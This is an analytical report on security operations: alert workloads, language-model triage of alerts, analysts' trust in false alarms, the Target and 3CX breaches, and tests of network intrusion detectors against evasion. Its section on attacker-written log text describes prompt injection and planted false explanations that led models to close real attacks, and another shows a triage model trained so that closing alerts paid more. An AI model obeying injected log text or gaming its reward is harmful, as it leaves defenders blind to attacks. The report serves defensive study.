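Handling 24,000 alerts a day at 21.4 seconds each would take about 143 hours, or 18 eight-hour shifts. The time per alert comes from an experiment described in the next section. Nine people working 40-hour weeks can together supply an average of about 51 hours a day. The next table applies the same time per alert to NCSA's exact daily averages.

| Alerts to review | Alerts a day | Hours a day | Eight-hour shifts |
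|---|---|---|---|
| All, 2018–2020 | 134,738 | 801 | 100 |
| All, 2020–2022 | 24,965 | 148 | 19 |
| 2020–2022, after automatic blocking | 13,764 | 82 | 10 |
| 2020–2022, after also removing known benign triggers | 5,924 | 35 | 4 |

The router handled 44.9% of the later period's alerts without an analyst, but benign triggers still made up about 57% of the rest. The last row shows what the SOC could have saved if it had had the researchers' lists of harmless causes from the start. Compiling those lists took a lot of manual work, and somebody has to update them as projects, testers and old machines come and go. The lists can also help an attacker, because the SOC will ignore alerts caused by a compromised machine that is on them.

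Analysts don't review thousands of alerts one by one. The database server's 1,101 alerts would take six and a half hours to review separately, but an analyst who sees them grouped by machine only has to recognise one incident. The system in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* reduced 4,732 signals a day to 85 grouped alerts. Each group takes longer to read than a single alert, so review time falls proportionally less than the number of items to review.

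Zeek also groups some activity before it writes the log. If an attacker scans 200 machines, Zeek records one alert and leaves out the list of targets. This saves space and attention, but only 52% of the later period's alerts identified a victim. Yang and colleagues recovered many of the missing victims from separate connection logs, expanding 14.4 million alerts to 49.5 million. NCSA deletes those logs after two years, so investigators can't do the same for older alerts.

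The number of attempts may be growing. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The agency said the attackers exploit familiar weaknesses, but faster, more persistently, on a larger scale and at lower cost. Automatic blocking can handle many failed attempts, but speed is a bigger problem for a team that took almost three and a half hours to respond to the first alert about its database server.

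### Triage by language models

A language model can read an alert, search the logs for related activity, and close the alert or pass it to an analyst. Analysts may never see the alerts it closes, so a fair test has to count the real attacks among them as well as the false alarms.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* gave two of Google's Gemini models the grouped alerts from its simulated company. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) replayed a four-day recording of a network under attack and had GPT-4.1 investigate 1,247 alerts, 225 of them related to the attack. It compared its own system, AIDA, with five common ways of organising the model's work. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet on two much smaller sets, one of them from CICIDS2017.

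| Test | Model and design | False alarms removed | Attacks wrongly closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated company | Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 92% | 17 of 39 |
| Simulated company | Gemini 4 | 90% | 12 of 39 |
| Four-day recording | GPT-4.1, a few searches and one decision | 99.9% | 91 of 225 |
| Four-day recording | GPT-4.1, checks its own answer | 93% | 158 of 225 |
| Four-day recording | GPT-4.1, AIDA | 98.8% | 7 of 225 |
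| TII-SRC-23 dataset | GPT-5 | 100% | 2 of 50 |
| TII-SRC-23 dataset | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 92% | 0 of 50 |
| CICIDS2017 | GPT-5 | 100% | 1 of 5 |
| CICIDS2017 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90% | 1 of 5 |

The simulated company's figures count whole attacks whose alerts had all been closed, while the other figures count individual alerts. With one miss in only five cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 72%.

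Tsegai and colleagues found that many of GPT-4.1's errors followed searches that returned nothing. With one common design, the model closed 98.6% of attack alerts when all its searches came back empty, compared with 30.3% when at least one returned a record. An empty result may only mean that the model searched for the wrong thing. Asking the model to check its own answer made the results worse. One design that did this corrected 25 wrong decisions but changed 132 correct ones to wrong ones.

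In AIDA, one copy of the model gathers evidence and proposes a verdict, a second challenges the verdict without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a third decides. AIDA can close an alert only if it has found evidence of a harmless cause or completed enough of its search. Running it would cost about $0.11 an alert, or about $1,500 a day for the 13,764 daily alerts left after NCSA's automatic blocking. If it sent harmless alerts to analysts at the same rate as in the test, they would receive about 160 a day, which is roughly an hour's work at 21.4 seconds each.

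NCSA could not count on that rate, because the attack alerts in the test set were easy to separate from the harmless ones. Two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A filter that escalated every alert from those two rules and closed the rest would have missed only five attack alerts and raised no false alarms, better than AIDA on both counts. Nobody would have known in advance which two rules to choose, but AIDA's result on a test this simple is weak evidence that it can investigate alerts well. The alerts were also mostly about scanning, which NCSA's router often blocks without help.

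AIDA also did well on a second recording, catching 19 of 20 attack alerts with two false alarms. However, it may not need its elaborate structure. On a sample of 300 alerts, the first copy of the model working alone had an F1 of 0.917, against 0.952 for the full system, but the sample was too small to confirm the difference. Much of the improvement over the common designs may therefore come from better investigation instructions, which the team had adjusted using other alerts from the first recording.

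GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so newer models may make fewer of these mistakes. But Gemini 4, a much newer model, still closed almost a third of the attacks in the simulated company.

### Limiting what the model can close

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* got better results by limiting which alerts the model could close. In its final design, fixed rules send the most suspicious alerts straight to analysts, and the model can close others only if it reports at least 90% confidence. Over three simulated periods, the system detected 127 of 209 attacks, and only 25 of those 127 were subject to the model's decision. The model removed about two thirds of the false positives, leaving 5.8 a day, and missed none of the 25 attacks. In three new simulations, it missed 4 of 23.

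The restrictions make the model remove fewer false alarms. The fixed rules also limit what the system can find. It detected 88% of the kinds of attack used to tune the rules and 17% of other kinds.

The simulated company suffered about 49 attacks a day. NCSA had eleven successful attacks in 1,329 days of logs, or about one every four months. At that rate, 5.8 false positives a day would add up to about 700 for each successful attack. Analysts could still manage to read 5.8 alerts a day, but almost all of them would be false.

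Training a model specifically for triage can also teach it to close too much. The same study trained a small model with a reward of 1 for closing a false alarm and −1 for closing an attack. Sending an attack to an analyst earned 0.5, and sending a false alarm earned nothing. If $p$ is the probability that an alert is an attack, closing it has an expected reward of $(1-p)-p = 1-2p$, and sending it on has an expected reward of $0.5p$. Closing pays more whenever

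$$1-2p > 0.5p, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p < 0.4$$

The model could therefore maximise its reward by closing an alert that had a 39% chance of being an attack. In all six training runs, the share of alerts about unfamiliar kinds of attack that it wrongly closed rose, from 36% before this training to between 43% and 86%. The incentive is a plausible explanation, but the study couldn't confirm it, and a penalty five times as large gave mixed results.

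A real SOC would need a much larger penalty for closing an alert that is an attack. If that penalty is $L$, the break-even probability is $1/(L+1.5)$, so $L$ would have to be about 98 for the model to forward every alert with at least a 1% chance of being an attack. The model would then send analysts many more false alarms.

### Text written by the attacker

Logs contain text that outsiders choose, such as the web addresses they request and the names of their programs. A language model reads this text along with the evidence, so an attacker can try to influence its verdict without changing the attack.

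Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, tested three commercial models on 12,847 log entries, a fifth of which contained hostile text. The text was meant to hide activity, create false alarms, extract information or take over the model's output, and it succeeded 83.4% of the time on average. Filtering the input, strengthening the model's instructions and checking its output reduced the success rate by about 90%, to 8.4%.

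*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* found that fixed instructions to the model rarely worked. They made flash-lite close one additional attack and Gemini 4 none. The two studies used different models, tasks and definitions of success, so their rates aren't directly comparable.

False explanations worked better than instructions. An automated attacker wrote plausible reasons for its activity, such as authorised maintenance, and tried again if the model didn't close the alert. Of the attacks that flash-lite had not already closed by mistake, it closed 22% after the first attempt and 56% within eight attempts. Gemini 4 closed 17% after the first attempt, and up to three more attempts did not increase that share. Telling a model to treat log text as data doesn't prevent this, because a false explanation can still mislead the model when it is treated as data. An analyst could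 check with the maintenance team, but a model that only has the logs can't tell a real benign trigger from an invented one.

The automated attacker also targeted seven attacks in the study's final design. It got Gemini 4 to close the targeted alert in two of them, but both attacks stayed in the analysts' queue because each had also raised an alert elsewhere that the attacker's text couldn't reach.

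## How false alarms change analysts' decisions and trust

False alarms take up a security team's time, as the workload estimates for NCSA suggest. They may also make analysts slower to believe the next alarm, even when it is real. This effect is harder to measure because a SOC records which alarms its analysts closed but seldom why. The evidence comes from experiments, interviews and a few well-known breaches.

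### An experiment with two false-alarm shares

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* tested 52 volunteers at the University of North Carolina Wilmington. They came from computing mailing lists, the university's IT security office and two security courses, so most were probably not working analysts. Each played a junior analyst who had to dismiss an alarm or pass it to a senior colleague.

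All the alarms were about "impossible travel", where a user logs in from two cities too far apart for the time between the logins, such as Seattle and Moscow within two hours. Harmless causes included mobile phones, cloud servers and private networks that hide a user's location. Participants had a playbook with typical travel times and a level of concern for each city.

Each participant judged 50 alarms, plus two more as attention checks. For one group, 25 of the 50 alarms were false (50%), and for the other, 43 were false (86%). The rest were real attacks. The researchers did not tell participants the share of false alarms or whether their answers were right. They excluded one person who failed an attention check.

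The table gives recall and precision for the participants' decisions, counting each alarm they passed on as a detection.

| Measure | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, median | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Recall, mean | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Precision, median | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Precision, mean | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Correct decisions, mean | 75% | 76% |
| Time for the whole task, median | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |
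| Time per alarm, mean | 15.6 seconds | 21.4 seconds |

The lower share of real attacks among the alerts, rather than worse judgement, explains nearly all of the fall in precision. The mean scores imply that people in the 50% group passed on 78% of real attacks and about 28% of false alarms. At those rates, someone given 7 real attacks and 43 false alarms would pass on about 5.5 and 12 of them, for a precision of 0.31. The same calculation with the median scores gives 0.39. The 86% group's actual precision was close to these figures, and the group passed on a slightly smaller share of its false alarms, about 23%.

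A senior analyst would still receive a much worse queue from the second group, but the experiment doesn't show that false alarms made people worse at telling attacks from harmless events. One participant in the 86% group reported passing on many more alarms than seemed necessary because they didn't want to miss a threat.

Participants may have taken longer because they became more suspicious and checked more carefully, or because false alarms take longer to judge. If real attacks took about 8 seconds to judge and false alarms about 24 in both groups, the different proportions of false alarms alone would produce both groups' average times. The researchers did not compare decision times for real attacks and false alarms.

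The second group's mean recall was nine percentage points lower, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.098). This is weak evidence that recall stayed the same, because there were only seven real attacks and one miss lowered a participant's recall by 14 points. The sessions also lasted about an hour, whereas analysts might lose trust in a tool over months. The two groups reported similar levels of frustration and mental effort.

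### When real attacks are rarer

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* cites a phishing study by Sawyer and Hancock (2018) that found worse detection when attacks were very rare. Participants handled 300 emails in a simulated office job, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect: people are worse at spotting rare things, even after allowing for how seldom they occur.

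The two results are compatible if detection suffers only when real attacks are much rarer than the 14% in Wilmington. But the tasks were quite different. The email participants looked through ordinary messages that no alarm had flagged, so 1% was the base rate of attacks among all messages. In a SOC, analysts review items that a detector has already flagged as suspicious.

Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox", in which automation removes most attacks and the human operator becomes more likely to miss those that remain. They also consider how someone could create this condition deliberately. An attacker who can set off many false alarms might make a real alarm easier to miss without disguising the attack.

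Earlier experiments on alarms outside security suggest how distrust could have the same result. People who know that an alarm system is right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time tend to act on about that share of its alarms. If they chose which alarms to act on at random, they would miss three quarters of the real events with a system that was right 25% of the time. When people have too little information to check alarms, they tend to accept all of them or ignore all of them. The Wilmington volunteers had no reliability figure and could check each alarm against the playbook, which may be why they didn't start dismissing every alarm.

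### How analysts check an alarm

Alahmadi and colleagues found a similar process for checking alarms in all seven SOCs they visited. A central system usually collects alerts from security tools, activity logs and information about the organisation's machines. When this data matches a rule, the system raises an alarm, and an analyst decides whether it is real. Analysts check, for example, whether the activity is still going on and which programs were running on the server.

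The answers often depend on facts that nobody has given the SOC. One team investigated a flood of unusual network messages and eventually learned that colleagues had installed a new security tool. The networking staff sat next to the analysts but knew nothing about it. Another team spent time investigating a large data transfer from a customer to an outside company before discovering that the customer had just bought that company.

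Analysts at outsourced SOCs have particular reasons to forward doubtful alarms to the customer. They often can't see the customer's full network, and they worry about looking incompetent or incurring fines if they miss something. Forwarding an alarm is safer for them but leaves the customer to investigate it.

Analysts trusted alarms from rules they had written for their own network, especially rules that combined several sources. They had much less faith in commercial tools that gave a one-sentence description and kept the detection logic secret. One incident responder said they had no "high respect" for a tool that did not show why it had raised an alarm. These complaints suggest that distrust comes from alarms analysts cannot check as well as from false ones.

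The "99%" in the paper's title is one lead analyst's estimate. One survey respondent reported finding a real threat in 1 of every 100 alerts investigated, while another reported 50 in every 200. The finding that most supposed false positives are benign triggers rests largely on another interviewee's experience.

### Whether false positives are a major problem

Some practitioners don't consider false positives a serious problem. Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019), in *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, interviewed eight analysts and ten managers from several industries. Fifteen of the 18 said false positives were not a major issue. According to the paper's introduction, no participants considered them a major issue, but the detailed results show that one analyst and two managers did. The most common complaint, raised by 71% of analysts and 60% of managers, was that SOCs could not see all the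 devices on their networks.

In the Oxford survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 14 of 20 practitioners agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming.

Different definitions could explain much of this disagreement. Suppose a SOC receives 1,000 alarms, of which 20 are real attacks, 80 are false alarms with no security event behind them, and 900 are benign triggers. An analyst who counts only the 80 as false positives would say they make up 8% of alarms, while one who also counts the benign triggers would say 98%.

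But there is no direct evidence that the two groups used different definitions. Kokulu and colleagues define a false positive as legitimate activity that a system classifies as malicious, which seems to include benign triggers. Their interviewees may have had a narrower definition in mind, but the paper doesn't report this. The Oxford survey defined false positives narrowly, as a tool detecting a security event when none has occurred, and most respondents still agreed.

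The two studies also measured different things. The survey asked whether false positives were frequent, while Kokulu's team reported whether they were a major issue. A SOC can have many false positives and still consider them manageable. All 18 of Kokulu's interviewees corrected false positives by hand as they encountered them, and one manager was proud of how well their own team did this.

Another manager warned that a SOC could eliminate every false positive only by missing some real attacks. A SOC that has adjusted its tools too far may therefore report few problems with false positives while missing some attacks. Researchers can't detect this through interviews, because interviewees don't know about the attacks their tools missed.

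Some interviewees may also have named a cause of false positives as their main problem. They blamed high false positive rates partly on poor visibility of the network. An analyst who can't find out what a machine is for will have trouble ruling out an alarm about it, and may complain about the missing inventory of machines instead of the alarm.

### Correct decisions without correct explanations

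Interviews also can't show how well analysts judge actual alarms. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested this in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, at a SOC in German-speaking Europe. In April 2025, 12 full-time analysts had 30 minutes to judge six cases from their own network, using their normal tools. For each case, they decided whether the alarm was real and wrote down why.

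| Case | Correct answer | Correct decisions, out of 12 | Correct explanations, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled scan for vulnerabilities | Harmless | 12 | 8 |
| Developers' connections that a firewall rule allowed | Harmless | 11 | 1 |
| Blocked connection to an attacker's control server | Attack | 9 | 5 |
| Windows checking its internet connection | Harmless | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated packets from a Wi-Fi device | Harmless | 9 | 3 |
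| Malicious script that antivirus software had quarantined | Attack | 10 | 4 |

The analysts made 60 correct decisions out of 72 (83%), but only 39% of their explanations were correct. That figure appears to be 22 of the 57 explanations they wrote for correct decisions, although the results for individual cases add up to 23.

The gap was clearest in the developer case, where eleven analysts correctly dismissed the alarm but only one correctly explained why it was harmless. Some of the others confirmed that the activity had simply seemed normal to them. Dismissing an alarm for that reason is risky, because attackers can imitate normal activity.

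Correctly explaining a false alarm also helps the SOC prevent the next one. For example, if analysts know that a scheduled scan caused the alarm, someone can exempt that scanner at the scheduled time. An exemption based only on the alarm looking harmless is likely to be too broad or to miss the cause.

The researchers may have underestimated what the analysts understood. They counted an explanation as correct if it showed an understanding of the cause or would help another analyst, and they rejected answers that only repeated the alarm's name. They acknowledge that some analysts may have known the reason but expressed it badly. Most analysts also said they had too little time, even though they had about five minutes per case, far longer than the 21.4 seconds per alarm in the Wilmington experiment. The earlier workload estimates for NCSA could therefore be much too low for alarms that need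 investigation.

The study is also inconsistent about the Windows case. It scores the alarm as false, but a footnote calls it a true alarm and says the machine should never have produced this traffic. If the footnote is right, the analysts made 54 correct decisions, or 75%.

Analysts often complained that information was missing, but nearly everything they asked for was in the logs or the SOC's database of machines. They had trouble finding and combining it in the time available. The three best performers compared several log fields and searched the database for related activity. Neither experience nor confidence predicted good explanations. One confident analyst finished in 18 minutes without looking at the detailed fields and was among the three worst.

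### Five properties of a useful alarm

Based on their interviews, Alahmadi and colleagues propose five properties that would make alarms easier to check.

| Property | What the tool should do | Problem from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Keep false alarms low and treat benign triggers separately | A rule for database attacks raised an alarm whenever a furniture seller sold a "drop table" |
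| Explainable | Give a reason that an analyst can understand | Some descriptions were too short to act on |
| Analytical | Help analysts investigate and test their ideas | Analysts had to connect related events themselves |
| Contextual | Include facts about the network and the business | A customer's network was quiet on Fridays because its staff were off work |
| Transferable | Adapt to each organisation | Organisations with the same tools had very different networks |

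The researchers have not tested these recommendations. The European field study supports the call for context, because the scheduled scan, the case with one clear clue (the scanner's identity), had the most correct explanations. The cases that analysts found hardest had clues spread over several fields or buried among thousands of events.

Alahmadi and colleagues suggest making learned detectors more reliable by training them on analysts' feedback. This could reduce benign triggers, but it would also introduce the analysts' mistakes as label noise. In the field study, three of 12 analysts wrongly dismissed the connection to the attacker's control server, so a quarter of the labels for that connection would have been wrong if a detector had been trained on their decisions.

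The researchers also recommend training separate detectors for particular kinds of malicious activity, since a detector that looks for every kind may raise more false alarms. They acknowledge that a detector with few features could be easier to evade, and suggest combining several specialised detectors.

### Why automatic blocking stays off

A tool could block or delete suspicious files itself if analysts are slow to act, but Alahmadi and colleagues write that most SOCs avoid automatic decisions that could disrupt business, because false positives have made them distrust their tools. They make this claim in their introduction and don't support it with evidence from their interviews.

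Other practitioners have also given false positives as a reason to limit automation. An analyst told Kokulu and colleagues that automation should not be fully trusted "because of false positives". In 2014, two security experts told Reuters that the vast majority of customers of the security company FireEye had turned off its automatic deletion function, as quoted in *Target ignored its own warning system* (2014). They said the function was known for wrongly flagging data as malware, which could stop a company's email and web traffic.

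Distrust isn't the only reason SOCs don't block automatically. One manager in Kokulu's study had a device that detected many incidents but couldn't block them, because nobody had approved the money to install it where it could block them. Some SOCs do block automatically. NCSA's router handles nearly half of its alerts this way, perhaps because wrongly blocking an outside address usually does less damage than deleting a company's files.

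### Target, 2013

A breach that follows an ignored warning can show that distrust of alarms contributed to that breach, but not how often this happens. Such breaches are often cited as proof that false alarms lead to missed attacks, but they are a biased sample because an ignored alarm only becomes news if it was real.

In late 2013, attackers stole about 40 million payment card numbers from the US retailer Target, and personal details of up to 70 million customers. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) gives a timeline based on press reports and expert analyses. Target's FireEye system raised an alert on 30 November, when the attackers installed software to move the stolen data out of the network. The data began to leave on 2 December, so Target had about two days to prevent the theft. It learned of the breach from the US Department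 of Justice on 12 December.

Target's security team in Bangalore had passed the alerts to headquarters in Minneapolis, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Target knew of data breach Nov. 30, but declined to act*. Target confirmed that its staff had evaluated some of the attackers' activity and, in a statement quoted in Dark Reading's *Target Ignored Data Breach Alarms*, said the team had decided that it "did not warrant immediate follow up". The security team had also turned off FireEye's automatic deletion, according to two people cited in MPR News' *How Target blew the data breach* (2014) who had audited the system's performance.

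Nobody has documented why the team made either decision. The Senate report says only that staff might have considered the alert a false positive if the system raised alarms frequently, and it doesn't say how many alerts staff received. The experts' account of FireEye's other customers makes distrust a plausible reason for turning off deletion, but it is not evidence of Target's reasons.

The lack of follow-up has other possible explanations. The alert's generic name, "malware.binary", gave staff little idea of how serious it was. A former Target IT employee also told the Star Tribune that the company probably hadn't fully integrated FireEye into its daily security work. If so, staff may have lacked a clear procedure for handling the alert, whether or not they trusted it.

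Target's staff also had a second warning from the company's Symantec antivirus software, which had detected malicious activity on the same server around 28 November. Analysts told Alahmadi and colleagues that an alarm is more convincing when independent tools agree, but it is unclear whether anyone at Target compared the two warnings.

### 3CX, 2023

The case of 3CX, which makes business phone software and has more than 600,000 customers, offers more direct evidence of distrust. In March 2023, attackers hid malware in its desktop app, so customers received it from a supplier they trusted. Techdirt's *3CX Knew Its App Was Being Flagged By AV Platforms* reports that the security company SentinelOne saw a sharp rise in detections of the app by 22 March. That day, 3CX customers began discussing the warnings online as possible false positives.

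3CX's support staff knew about the warnings but took no action for a week, according to *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious but took no action* (Goodin, 2023), which drew on the company's own forum. The company began to respond after another security company, CrowdStrike, reported the attack on 29 March. The account in 3CX's *Security Incident Update* starts with the report the company received that day.

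CyberScoop's *‘They outsmarted us.’ 3CX CEO acknowledges mistakes handling potential supply chain cyberattack* quotes Nick Galea, 3CX's chief executive, on the reason for the delay. He said security products flagged apps like 3CX's quite frequently, so the company "didn't take it that seriously". It also checked the app on VirusTotal, where no antivirus product flagged it. A second check a few days later gave the same result, according to Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023).

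This is a first-hand statement that earlier false alarms affected the decision. Galea gave it after the breach and had an interest in making the mistake look reasonable, but the customers' discussions show that other people had the same suspicion before anyone knew about the attack. The case doesn't show how a SOC would have reacted, because 3CX was judging a warning about its own product and had good reason to want to believe the product was safe.

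3CX might have investigated further without the clean VirusTotal result, so it is hard to say how much the earlier false alarms mattered. But the result was weak evidence of safety, because new malware can pass every product on VirusTotal at first, as the challenge set in EMBER2024 shows. If half of new malware does so, and nearly all harmless files pass, a clean result only halves the odds that a warning is right.

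Checking how the app behaved could also have misled people. Huntress' *3CX VoIP Software Compromise Supply Chain Threats* reports that part of the malware waited seven days before contacting the attackers' servers. Anyone who installed the app and watched it for a day or two might have seen nothing wrong and concluded that the warning was false.

Johannes Ullrich of the SANS Technology Institute, which trains security staff, blamed 3CX's dismissal of the warnings for a significant delay that probably harmed its customers. His statement, *Comment*, also describes a separate incident in which Microsoft Defender wrongly flagged many Zoom links. Ullrich thought these false alarms might have led security teams to ignore valid warnings, but gave no example of a team that had.

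## Network detectors tested for transfer, evasion and false alarms together

The number of false alarms that reach analysts depends partly on which network a detector watches, and attackers can disguise attacks so that the detector misses more of them. Studies often test detectors on an unfamiliar network or against disguised attacks, but not both. Atif and Ali (2026), in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, tested two detectors under both conditions. The detectors tied on their home network, but one did much better on an unfamiliar network and the other against disguised attacks.

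### Moving a detector to another network

The first detector was XGBoost, a widely used program for training boosted decision trees. The second was RoBERTa, a fairly small language model from 2019, which Atif and Ali trained further to classify flows. RoBERTa reads text, so they turned each flow record into a string of feature names and values. XGBoost received only the values.

Atif and Ali took 50,000 harmless and 50,000 malicious flows from each of two simulated benchmarks, UNSW-NB15 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Another team had re-extracted both datasets from the original packets with the same 43 features, so each feature has the same definition in both. Re-extraction doesn't correct wrong labels or unrealistic attacks, and earlier audits found serious faults in both datasets. Some of the figures below are calculated from Atif and Ali's other published scores.

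| Trained on | Tested on | F1, XGBoost | F1, RoBERTa | Recall, XGBoost | Recall, RoBERTa | FPR, XGBoost | FPR, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | UNSW-NB15 | 0.997 | 0.994 | 99.9% | 99.6% | 0.57% | 0.81% |
| UNSW-NB15 | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.812 | 0.658 | 87.1% | 87.1% | 27.5% | 77.6% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | UNSW-NB15 | 0.073 | 0.060 | 3.9% | 3.2% | 2.9% | 2.3% |

When the detectors moved from UNSW-NB15 to the other network, they caught the same share of attacks, but RoBERTa flagged 38,780 of the 50,000 harmless flows. Its F1 was 0.66, slightly below the 0.67 that a detector would get by flagging every flow, since half the test flows were malicious. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless flows left alone, shows the problem more clearly than F1. It was 80% for XGBoost and 55% for RoBERTa, compared with 50% for guessing.

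When trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and tested on UNSW-NB15, both detectors missed at least about 96% of attacks. Atif and Ali suggest this is because most attacks in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 are floods and password guessing, which produce a lot of traffic. A detector trained on them may learn to associate attacks with heavy traffic, and then miss the quieter probes and exploits in UNSW-NB15. They couldn't check this because they didn't record results for each type of attack.

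RoBERTa's results come from a single training run for each network. XGBoost's transfer scores were identical in four runs, but a random forest's F1 in the same test ranged from 0.57 to 0.76, so RoBERTa's false positive rate might also have been quite different in another run.

### Features that gave the attackers' machines away

XGBoost transferred this well only after Atif and Ali removed features that could reveal which machine had sent the traffic. The clearest example is time-to-live, a counter in every packet that the sender's operating system sets, usually to 64, 128 or 255, and each router lowers by one. Its value therefore gives a rough idea of the sender's operating system and distance. In UNSW-NB15, different machines produced the harmless and the malicious traffic, so a detector can do well by telling the machines apart.

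To find other suspect features, they trained a very simple rule on each feature alone and looked for any that nearly separated the classes. They then removed the suspect features in three stages and tested XGBoost after each. The false positive rates for the first two stages can be calculated from the published F1 scores and miss rates.

| Removed | F1, same network | F1, new network | Attacks missed, new network | FPR, new network | Balanced accuracy, new network |
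|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-to-live | 0.997 | 0.05 | 97% | about 38% | 33% |
| Also packet lengths | 0.997 | 0.03 | 99% | about 4% | 49% |
| Also three TCP features | 0.997 | 0.81 | 13% | 27% | 80% |

The same-network score hardly changed, so a team that tested only on the same network would have had no reason to prefer the third set. Atif and Ali suggest that the dip from 0.05 to 0.03 occurred because packet lengths also contained information that was useful on both networks. But removing the packet lengths cut the FPR from about 38% to 4%, while recall was close to zero either way. Each removal improved balanced accuracy, which went from worse than guessing to about as good as guessing.

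A more serious problem is that they chose the third set because XGBoost did best with it on the new network, and then compared the two detectors on that same network. This probably favours XGBoost, since RoBERTa had to use features picked for the other model. The choice also relied on thousands of labelled attacks from the new network, which a real team wouldn't have when it first installed a detector there. The same features didn't help when the training and test networks were swapped.

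### Moving attacks towards the average harmless flow

For the evasion test, Atif and Ali returned to UNSW-NB15 and shifted each attack flow towards the average harmless flow. If $x$ is the attack's features and $\mu$ the average of the harmless training flows, the disguised version is

$$x' = (1-\varepsilon)x + \varepsilon\mu$$

The strength $\varepsilon$ runs from 0, which changes nothing, to 1, which replaces the attack's values with the harmless average. For example, if an attack flow has 1,000 packets and the average harmless flow has 40, a strength of 0.5 gives 520 packets. The method changed 23 of the 29 remaining features and left categories such as the protocol unchanged. It also kept packet and byte counts as whole numbers and prevented negative values.

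| Strength | F1, XGBoost | F1, RoBERTa | Attacks caught, XGBoost | Attacks caught, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.997 | 0.994 | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.970 | 0.980 | 95% | 97% |
| 0.2 | 0.619 | 0.968 | 45% | 94% |
| 0.4 | 0.820 | 0.888 | 70% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 0.772 | 0.945 | 63% | 90% |
| 0.7 | 0.655 | 0.925 | 49% | 87% |

RoBERTa has a large advantage at strengths of 0.15 and above. XGBoost's recall falls, recovers and falls again, which Atif and Ali attribute to the sharp cut-offs in decision trees. A change may push a flow across one cut-off and make it look harmless, and a larger change can push it across another and make it look hostile again.

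Nobody has established why RoBERTa did better. The feature names in its input may have helped, as Atif and Ali suggest. Or the disguised flows may have looked artificial, since an average can be unlike any real flow. For example, if half of all harmless flows have 2 packets and half have 98, the average is 50, which none of them has. At full strength, where every disguised attack had the same values, XGBoost missed them all and RoBERTa flagged them all. This amounts to one decision per model, repeated 15,000 times, but it fits the idea that RoBERTa was reacting to unnatural values. If so, it might do worse against attacks that imitate a real harmless flow.

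The FPR stayed at 0.57% for XGBoost and 0.81% for RoBERTa at every strength because the test used the same 15,000 harmless flows each time. RoBERTa's low rate still shows that it wasn't catching disguised attacks by flagging everything. The test doesn't show how false alarms would change if harmless traffic changed too. Atif and Ali also didn't try disguised attacks on the unfamiliar network, where RoBERTa already flagged most harmless flows.

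### From rates to alarms

Half of the traffic in the test sets is malicious. The next table applies the measured recall and FPR to a more realistic mix of 1,000,000 flows, of which 1,000 are attacks.

| Situation | Attacks caught, XGBoost | False alarms, XGBoost | Precision, XGBoost | Attacks caught, RoBERTa | False alarms, RoBERTa | Precision, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home network | 999 | 5,700 | 15% | 996 | 8,100 | 11% |
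| New network | 871 | 274,500 | 0.3% | 871 | 774,800 | 0.1% |
| Home network, all attacks disguised at 0.5 | 632 | 5,700 | 10% | 903 | 8,100 | 10% |

At 21.4 seconds per alarm, the time from the Wilmington experiment, XGBoost's alarms would take about five eight-hour shifts to review on its original network and about 205 on the new one. Grouping related alarms would help, but hardly enough. A team could also raise the threshold after moving the detector, but Atif and Ali report results for only one threshold, so it isn't clear how many attacks it would still catch.

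On the home network, the choice between RoBERTa and XGBoost depends on how often attacks are disguised. If every attack is disguised, RoBERTa catches about 270 more attacks than XGBoost but raises about 2,400 more false alarms, or about nine for each extra attack caught. If none is disguised, RoBERTa raises the same number of extra false alarms and catches three fewer attacks. It is also about 5,800 times slower, so flows that XGBoost processes in one second would take RoBERTa more than an hour and a half.

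### Which changes an attacker can make

Changing 23 features at once may be impossible in real traffic. *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues, 2026) also moved attacks towards the average of harmless traffic, but sorted the features by how much control the attacker has over them. An attacker can directly change how long a flow lasts and how many packets and bytes the attacking machine sends. Totals and rates then change as a result. The attacker can't choose how much data the victim sends back, and the paper also treated the protocol and port numbers as fixed.

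The attacker used a stand-in model and never queried the real detector. Although the attacker could adjust only three features, the disguises worked well on two simulated networks of internet-connected devices. XGBoost's detection of distributed denial-of-service attacks fell from 100% to 14% on one network and from 96% to 38% on the other. The average change in duration was usually about a second or less.

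Debicha and colleagues gave the attacker one half of each dataset and the defender the other, so the attacker's stand-in model learned from the same simulated network as the defender's detector. An outside attacker would rarely have data that matched so closely. The method also calculates new flow records, and the results don't show that the altered traffic would do as much damage as the original.

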